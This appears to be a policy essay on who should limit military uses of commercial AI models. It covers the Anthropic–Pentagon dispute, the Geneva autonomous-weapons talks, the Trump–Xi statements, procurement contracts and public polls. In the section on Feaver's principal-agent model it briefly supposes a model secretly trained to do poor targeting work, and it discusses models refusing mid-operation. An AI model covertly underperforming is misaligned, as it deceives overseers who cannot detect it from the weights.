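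In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the armed forces and several research bodies access to the company's models on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry stressed sovereignty and listed no uses that Mistral forbids. Mistral has worked since February 2025 with Helsing, a German company that makes attack drones, so it evidently does not object to military work in general.

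The French are also worried that the US government could force an American supplier to cut them off. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. A European ministry that uses an American model has to consider what the US government might make the supplier do as well as what the supplier's own policy allows. Buying from Mistral, a French company, reduces the risk of US interference. It does less to protect against the supplier itself, which can still refuse a use or go out of business.

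| | Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's vote on military action | By custom, which governments do not always follow | Required before armed missions abroad | Required after four months |
| Parliament's vote on individual contracts | No | Yes, in committee, above €25 million | No |
| Position on autonomous weapons | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Opposes weapons entirely outside human control | Opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons |
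| Known deals | Palantir | Google cloud, disconnected from Google | Mistral |
| Published limits set by those suppliers | None found | None found | None found |

### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI to discuss the whole field, including the decision-support systems that are often left out of talks on weapons. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. A similar number supported a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

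The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, Reuters reported, and the United States and China declined. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Ukraine. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing and sharing information about national oversight.

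None of this is binding, so the countries that signed gave up little. The Pentagon already accepts most of these principles in its own policy, which suggests that the United States had reasons beyond their content for refusing to sign. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to commit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind Russia and China.

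### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The United Nations talks in Geneva could produce binding law, but only on lethal autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them.

A group of government experts met for 30 days over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, to draft the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia accepted the text, though Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that diplomats still doubted they would on the last day, 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister calling it an important step.

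The experts had struggled for years to agree on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in a draft from December 2025, describes one as an integrated combination of weapons and "technological components" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A commercial model connected to a drone could be one of those components, but decision-support systems would fall outside the description. Researchers at SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, had warned that governments might miss the chance to connect the weapons talks with the wider discussion of military AI.

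The text also lost some of its substance in the effort to reach consensus. According to an automatic transcript of a September meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil's delegate complained that the final version had weakened the prohibitions and dropped every reference to weapons being reliable and predictable, and to tracing how people used them. Austria blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes to a text that had taken three years. The American delegate praised the passages explaining how human judgement and control help forces comply with the law of war.

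The experts also left open when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. France and the United States both said they needed more time to work this out. If a developer replaces the commercial model inside a drone every few months, the answer could determine whether lawyers ever examine the version soldiers are using.

### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, then had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Most countries wanted a treaty. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5 for negotiations, with 9 abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

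| Country or group | Position in Geneva |
|---|---|
| United States | Five more years of talks, towards a non-binding agreement |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Develop rules, but only by consensus |
| India | Allow more time for discussion and avoid stigmatising the technology |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules now |

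The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November, summarised in Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, that governments can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would leave countries that ratify it under different law from those that do not. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Singapore, which would like binding rules eventually, said in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries that build autonomous weapons stayed out of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that existing law does not deal adequately with the specific risks of these weapons. It wants a ban on those that act unpredictably and on those that target people.

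Russia caused most of the delay. In September it argued that observers, such as the EU and campaign groups, had no automatic right to speak, according to the transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). In November it blocked the agenda over the same issue, so delegates had to continue in informal meetings. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, published before the final deal, reports that on the Thursday Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

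On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The parties kept the two-year period but dropped the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

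A treaty is still possible despite the change in wording. The experts can recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But they decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block one in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The United States did not get the five years it sought, but it avoided any commitment to binding rules.

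### What France and Germany wanted

Press accounts contradict each other on whether France and Germany support binding rules. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites the American broadcaster NPR, which counted both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, cites the Guardian, which listed them with Britain among the countries that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. The same account describes European and NATO countries as supporting a new protocol or being open to one, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

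In a third version, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiating an instrument without settling its legal status, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

Coyle's version fits the official record best. In September the French delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would accept a different mandate if everyone agreed on it. Germany asked for a "meaningful instrument" without saying whether it should be binding, and Britain wanted whatever could win broad support. During the conference France also sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules. NPR and The Guardian may each have reported half of a deliberately vague position.

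### Ways round a veto

Countries that want a treaty could try to avoid the consensus rule. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). In September Panama suggested using the convention's Article 8, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Russia could not then block the start of negotiations, but it might still be able to block the result, because the parties must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus.

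The other option is to negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa and South Korea warned in September that rival processes would divide countries further. A separate treaty would probably be stronger, but the United States, Russia and China could ignore it.

The legal form of an agreement also matters for suppliers. If a country ratified a ban on certain autonomous weapons, a contract there for "any lawful use" would no longer cover those weapons. A ban passed by Congress would have the same effect on US contracts. A voluntary agreement would not change what these contracts cover.

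### Trump and Xi on human involvement

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days before the Geneva deal. The main public account comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who handles the AI dialogue with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.

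Bessent described the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning. His first phrase, "any military decisions", would include a drone's choice of one truck over another. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The last version requires less than Directive 3000.09 already does, because a general who ordered an air campaign would satisfy it even if software selected every target.

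The Chinese account is vaguer still. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Volný, a Czech news site, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems. China has not publicly confirmed the wording Bessent described, though Xi may well have accepted it.

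Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He also said he was open to reasonable regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Neither the US nor China has published a text or explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. They also have not defined a "major" operation or what a person must do to count as involved.

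The earlier understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi was much narrower but better documented. According to the White House, they agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary echoed the point. The understanding was not a treaty and had no inspections either, but both governments publicly described the same commitment.

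The new understanding could cover far more weapons. American delegates in Geneva mentioned the leaders' talks while resisting a binding treaty. Even if the two countries agreed on a text, compliance would be difficult to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not, and either country could remove the approval step with a software update.

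## Who should set the limits?

Few people in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon think a company should command troops, or that the government must buy software on terms it dislikes. Amodei himself calls the choice of contractors the Pentagon's prerogative. The harder question is who should decide when the government wants to use a model in a way that is legal but that the supplier opposes.

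Hegseth and Michael would leave the decision to the elected government, acting within the law. Amodei argues that the supplier should have a say over its own product. Several legal scholars want Congress to decide by statute. OpenAI also supports new laws, but until they exist it relies on the contracts that companies negotiate with the Pentagon.

### The case for the elected government

Michael made the government's argument most directly in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* (2026). He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations. He called it "not democratic" for a company to add limits "above and beyond what Congress has passed", because nobody elected the company to make policy.

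One can accept this principle without trusting the Trump administration. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, doubts that this administration will stay within the law but agrees that the military must control its own tools. He argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then tell it which missions the plane could fly. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), radar, jet engines and GPS all came from private industry, and the companies had no veto over how they were used.

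In *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, uses Anthropic's own warnings to argue that if advanced AI is as powerful as a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a stronger claim to control it than the company does. That is a good argument for public control, but it does not show that a defence secretary should exercise that control alone. Congress decided who would control nuclear weapons by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the programme from the army to a civilian commission.

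Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael gave the example of a hypersonic missile from China that the military has 90 seconds to shoot down. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had put a similar case, with an intercontinental missile, to Amodei in January, and that he had replied, in effect, that officials could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

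If the official was right, the Pentagon had good reason to reject case-by-case permission. But officers know about a fixed ban beforehand and can plan to use something else.

The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* calls Anthropic's bans "extremely vague". This complaint is more serious, because officers cannot plan around a ban if they don't know what it covers. Scientific American reports that a senior official made a similar complaint to Axios, calling it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company. Peter Asaro, who co-founded a campaign for limits on military robots, told the magazine that asking an AI to look at any mass collection of data is, by a simple definition, mass surveillance. He said that, on a generous reading of the official's complaint, surveillance may have become impossible to define. Legislators would have the same difficulty defining it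 in a statute, but a court could settle the statute's meaning for everyone.

The Pentagon can also make a supplier's model more predictable by blocking updates to it. Senator Mark Kelly asked Michael why troops fighting Iran were still using Claude if it might refuse during a fight. Michael answered that the department had stopped all updates from Anthropic and frozen the code, according to Kelly's office. Testers can learn a lot about how a frozen model behaves, including what it refuses, although small changes in a prompt can still change its answer.

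### Where a supplier fits in the chain of authority

Research on civilian control of the military helps to test the claim that a supplier's limits undermine that control. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that politicians should set the goals of military action and leave professional officers considerable freedom in how to pursue them. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, gave a less reassuring account in *Armed Servants* (2003). In his model, borrowed from economics, civilian leaders are principals who delegate tasks to officers, their agents, who usually know more about those tasks.

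In Feaver's terms, an agent who does what the principal wants is "working", and one who substitutes his own preferences is "shirking". A diligent general can still shirk, for example by exaggerating the cost of a plan he dislikes. Whether officers obey depends on how far their preferences differ from the politicians', how closely the politicians monitor them, and how likely they think they are to be punished. Feaver also holds that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Officers may advise against a foolish policy, but they must then carry it out if it is legal.

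A company that has not signed a contract is not an agent in Feaver's model, and the right to be wrong does not oblige it to help. Once it signs, its duties are those in the contract. If Anthropic openly sells Claude with two bans on its use and the Pentagon accepts them, the company is not shirking by insisting on those terms, though it would be if it secretly trained Claude to do poor work on targeting. Officials would struggle to detect such training, because they cannot tell from a model's weights what it was trained to do. Feaver's model therefore supports close testing of suppliers' products, but gives little reason to treat an open contract term as disobedience.

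The Pentagon is an agent too. It answers to the president and Congress, who answer to voters, and they can learn something from a supplier's public refusal that they would otherwise miss. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz observed that Congress often waits for outsiders to raise a "fire alarm" instead of monitoring agencies itself. Anthropic's refusal served as such an alarm. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that Democratic senators and at least one Republican wanted the ultimatum withdrawn and insisted that Congress take part in the debate. Thom Tillis, the Republican, asked why the discussion was happening in public. If it had stayed in a boardroom, as he would have preferred, most senators might never have heard about it.

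This is a good argument for letting suppliers speak freely, but it doesn't show that they need a veto. A company could warn Congress about a use and keep supporting it, as officers do when they testify frankly and then follow orders. In practice, a company that has accepted the money and the terms has less reason to complain.

### What "any lawful use" assumes

Michael's argument is strongest where Congress has considered a use of AI and allowed it, and weaker where Congress has not dealt with the use. Amodei argues that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up". Congress wrote the main surveillance statutes when people had to read whatever the agencies collected, and no statute clearly addresses a model that profiles a million people from purchased data.

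Michael could reasonably reply that every legal system has gaps, and that the president should fill them because voters can remove him. This reply shows that the Pentagon's term assumes the executive should decide until the law catches up with AI. Hegseth can defend the term without believing that the law has already caught up.

But Congress has not necessarily consented to a military use just because it hasn't prohibited it. Unlike a private citizen, who may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, a government department is supposed to act under authority that someone has given it. The Pentagon also writes many of the rules that define what is allowed for weapons. In a Lawfare podcast on 2 March, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might in good faith feel protected by a reference to Pentagon guidelines, while the Pentagon was content with the reference because it could change the guidelines.

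### What a supplier may refuse

Rozenshtein thinks both sides are right in principle. Anthropic can keep its limits, the Pentagon can find another vendor, and neither should be able to force the other into a deal. But the form of the refusal still matters.

If a company declines to sell, the government can buy from another. A company that sells with conditions gives the government a useful product, but the government may come to depend on it and later regret the terms. If a model refuses in the middle of an operation, soldiers may already be relying on it. A surgeon can decline to take a patient, or agree to perform only certain operations, but she can't leave partway through surgery. A refusal the Pentagon has discovered in testing and accepted is more like a condition of sale, because officers have had a chance to prepare for it.

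A supplier can refuse a contract even if its reasons are mistaken. Anthropic supports most military work but rejects two uses, so its objection resembles that of a conscript who objects only to a particular war. American law excuses conscripts who object to all war on grounds of conscience, but the Supreme Court held in 1971 that it does not excuse those who object only to a particular war. Conscripts need an exemption because the law compels them to serve, whereas Anthropic can decline a contract without one. The Pentagon can likewise stop buying from Anthropic without a finding of sabotage.

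It is less clear whose conscience is at stake. In practice a company's values are mostly those of the people who control it, and its staff and investors may disagree with them. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) criticises Amodei's hope of using AI to give democracies military superiority, because that hope rests on the assumption that those countries share a commitment to public wellbeing, peace and democratic control. The article accepts that the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs.

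### Reliability and values

Amodei gives a technical reason for refusing to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, and a mainly moral one for refusing mass surveillance. The technical reason is easier to defend to someone who does not share his politics, because Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails, others can test the company's claims, and the limit can end when the model improves. Amodei says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and that it did not accept.

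Software companies have long given warnings of this kind. For years, the standard licence for Java, a programming platform, said the software was not designed or intended for running nuclear facilities. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, hoped Anthropic's questions about the Venezuela raid were in the same spirit. She told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways", so it makes sense for a supplier to ask what the military is trying to do and how to help it do that safely.

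However, a buyer who has heard a warning can usually decide to take the risk. To justify a ban, Anthropic must also argue that the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, such as soldiers and civilians. That is true of weapons, but also of many other products the Pentagon buys. The department also has its own testers, and the supplier's claim to know best weakens as the Pentagon learns more about how a model performs.

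An argument about reliability also depends on accurate figures. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) puts the accuracy of Claude's target selection at about 60% in good conditions and 30% in bad weather. Those figures are probably not about Claude. They closely resemble ones that Bloomberg published in February 2024 for how accurately Maven recognised objects in images, months before Palantir offered Claude to defence agencies.

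Amodei's expertise is much less relevant to surveillance. He may understand better than most people what a model can do with a million phone records, but he has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Rozenshtein, who considers Anthropic's limits a plausible starting point, points out that AI analysis of public information might help agencies find real threats. Amodei's moral convictions are reason enough to withhold his company's help, but they don't entitle him to decide what the government may do with somebody else's model.

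### The number of suppliers

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) objects that a few unaccountable firms have "effective veto power" over how the United States uses AI. The strength of that veto depends on how many other suppliers the government can turn to. Suppose each supplier has an even chance of refusing a particular use, and decides independently. All of them would refuse one time in eight if there were three suppliers, and about one time in a billion if there were thirty. Real companies don't decide independently, because they compete for the same staff and watch each other. Hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google, for example, signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But a larger market still makes it much less likely that every supplier will refuse.

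The time it takes to switch suppliers also matters. OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. According to Mother Jones, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, wrote in June that xAI's Grok had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. He was helping to argue that Elon Musk's data centres were important to national security, so he had a reason to stress Grok's contribution. But commanders had come to depend on Claude. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

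A company's limit restrains the government most when there are few alternative suppliers, but that is also when the objection that the company holds an unelected veto is most convincing. When there are many suppliers, the limit is easy to defend as a matter of conscience but barely restrains the government, which can turn to a competitor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon in effect, "We'll do whatever you want".

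If the Pentagon had a good enough open-weight model, it would not need a supplier's cooperation. The only firm limits left would be public law and the Pentagon's own policy.

### A new president or a new owner

People who support Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a company that refused a president they liked. Rozenshtein imagines an administration in 2029 that uses xAI's models, but xAI will not support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be able to drop xAI. Anyone who agrees accepts that the government may drop a supplier over its terms, whether or not those terms are admirable.

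The government's position needs the same test. A later administration could buy phone location data and use a model to profile everyone who visits gun shops, saying that it is looking for violent militias. Many people who now support "any lawful use" would surely want somebody to object. Even if they trust one secretary's judgement, his successor would inherit the same contract term and might have worse judgement.

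A new owner or chief executive could also drop Anthropic's two bans or add others, such as a ban on helping a particular ally. A signed contract would protect the government from new restrictions until it ended, but the public would have no say in the decision. Musk's choices about Starlink in Ukraine showed how much can depend on one person's judgement.

### The case for Congress

Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should make the rules, because only legislation can outlast both the supplier and the president. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also calls for Congress to act. Another Lawfare article notes that Michael's own argument supports leaving the decision to Congress. If it is undemocratic for a company to add to what Congress has passed,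 Congress is the obvious body to decide whether to add anything.

This position fits the theory of civilian control well, since Congress is one of the Pentagon's principals and its members face voters. It also involves both parties, unlike a secretary's memo. Its weakness is that Congress may do nothing while the Pentagon goes on using the models, or may pass a law with so many exceptions that it changes little.

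In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the executive branch should need congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. A president can normally go ahead unless Congress forbids it, and he can veto the ban. If he needed approval first, either chamber could stop him by declining to vote. Congress would still have to enact that requirement, probably with a president's signature, and a slow Congress could hold up useful systems. The idea therefore makes much more sense for a short list of uses, such as profiling Americans, than for every new version of a chatbot.

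If Congress expressly allowed a kind of surveillance after a public debate, Amodei could no longer reasonably argue that the law had failed to catch up with the technology. Anthropic could still decline to help, because allowing the Pentagon to do something doesn't require a company to assist. But Congress could also decide, as Rozenshtein notes, what companies must or must not build into the AI systems they sell to the government, so a supplier that asks Congress to set the rules has to accept that it may dislike them.

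### Contracts in the meantime

Until Congress acts, contracts can set limits quickly. OpenAI and the Pentagon took only days to write a limit on using purchased data to track Americans, while Congress has argued about such data for years. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues more generally that a government can influence how engineers design a system by writing its legal and policy aims into the purchase, whereas lawyers review a weapon to decide whether forces may lawfully use it. For example, the government could require detailed logs or a display that shows an officer how uncertain a recommendation is.

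Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Unlike a statute, a contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public usually cannot read its terms. A supplier's remedies tend to arrive months or years after the disputed use, and ending the contract cannot undo what the government has already done.

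People who aren't party to the contract have almost no way to enforce it. An American whom the Pentagon tracked in violation of OpenAI's terms would struggle to sue for breach of contract, even if she found out. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let public clinics sue over drug prices under agreements between manufacturers and the government, although those agreements were partly meant to lower the clinics' costs.

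Contract terms can also affect people who had no part in negotiating them. According to a comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), Anthropic's models reach the British defence ministry mainly through Palantir, so a dispute in Washington could disrupt an ally's work. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and its requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems.

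The history of OpenAI's deal supports both sides. Altman admitted that the deal was "rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman attributes the March amendment to public anger, including a boycott that helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, rather than to any formal review. A defender could reply that public pressure worked, and faster than it usually does on Congress. But it worked because OpenAI had published some of the deal's language. Customers can't protest terms they haven't seen, and most of the Pentagon's AI agreements remain secret.

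OpenAI's better argument is that its classifiers can stop a forbidden use as it happens. Tillipman accepts that this may be the most meaningful protection available, but doubts that it would survive a serious disagreement, given Hegseth's demand for models without usage constraints. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and that he hoped the government would keep working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The classifiers are a weak substitute for a law if they last only as long as the government tolerates them.

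Contracts also need competent people to manage them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that officials are gaining power to waive requirements while retirements, buyouts and job cuts shrink the staff who oversee procurement. It would be sensible to use contracts to specify testing, records and technical controls, and to publish any terms that affect the public's rights. Private negotiation is a poor way to decide whether the military may profile citizens, even if the resulting clause is well drafted.

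### What Americans told pollsters

All sides in this argument appeal to democracy, so voters' views are relevant. Morning Consult surveyed Americans two days before Hegseth's deadline, for ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In March, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question for The Economist, and Change Research, in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), offered voters a compromise as a third choice. Quinnipiac University, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about military uses of AI but not who should set limits.

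| Poll | Date and sample | Question, as the pollster summarises it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Should companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | 53% allow limits, 29% full access |
| YouGov | 6–9 March, Americans | Should companies be able to restrict how the military uses their AI, or should the military be able to use it any way it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
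| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military may use it regardless |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | Support or oppose the military using AI to select targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | The same | Support or oppose the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes? | 45% support, 44% oppose |

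In all three polls that asked, more people sided with the companies, but the wording of the questions may have favored that answer. The phrase "any way it wants" overstates the Pentagon's request, which was for any lawful use. None of the polls offered the option, which both Rozenshtein and Amodei accept, of letting the company keep its terms and the government buy elsewhere. ITIF, which commissioned the first poll, also has corporate supporters.

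Party loyalty seems to explain much of the result. In YouGov's poll, Democrats said by 64% to 10% that companies should be able to restrict military use, while Republicans disagreed by 47% to 24%. Yet in ITIF's poll, 65% of Republicans had agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants to use their products differently. Respondents to that question did not have to choose between a company and the military, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that some people would change their answer under a different president.

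Many respondents also knew little about the subject. In February, 56% told Morning Consult that they had heard not much or nothing at all about the dispute. By September, after months of war with Iran, a survey by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs, reported by Mother Jones, found that only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI there.

When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%. The military and AI companies each got 14%, and a quarter of respondents were unsure. Change Research did not list Congress among its main answers on who should decide, but many voters who chose "something else" asked for congressional oversight.
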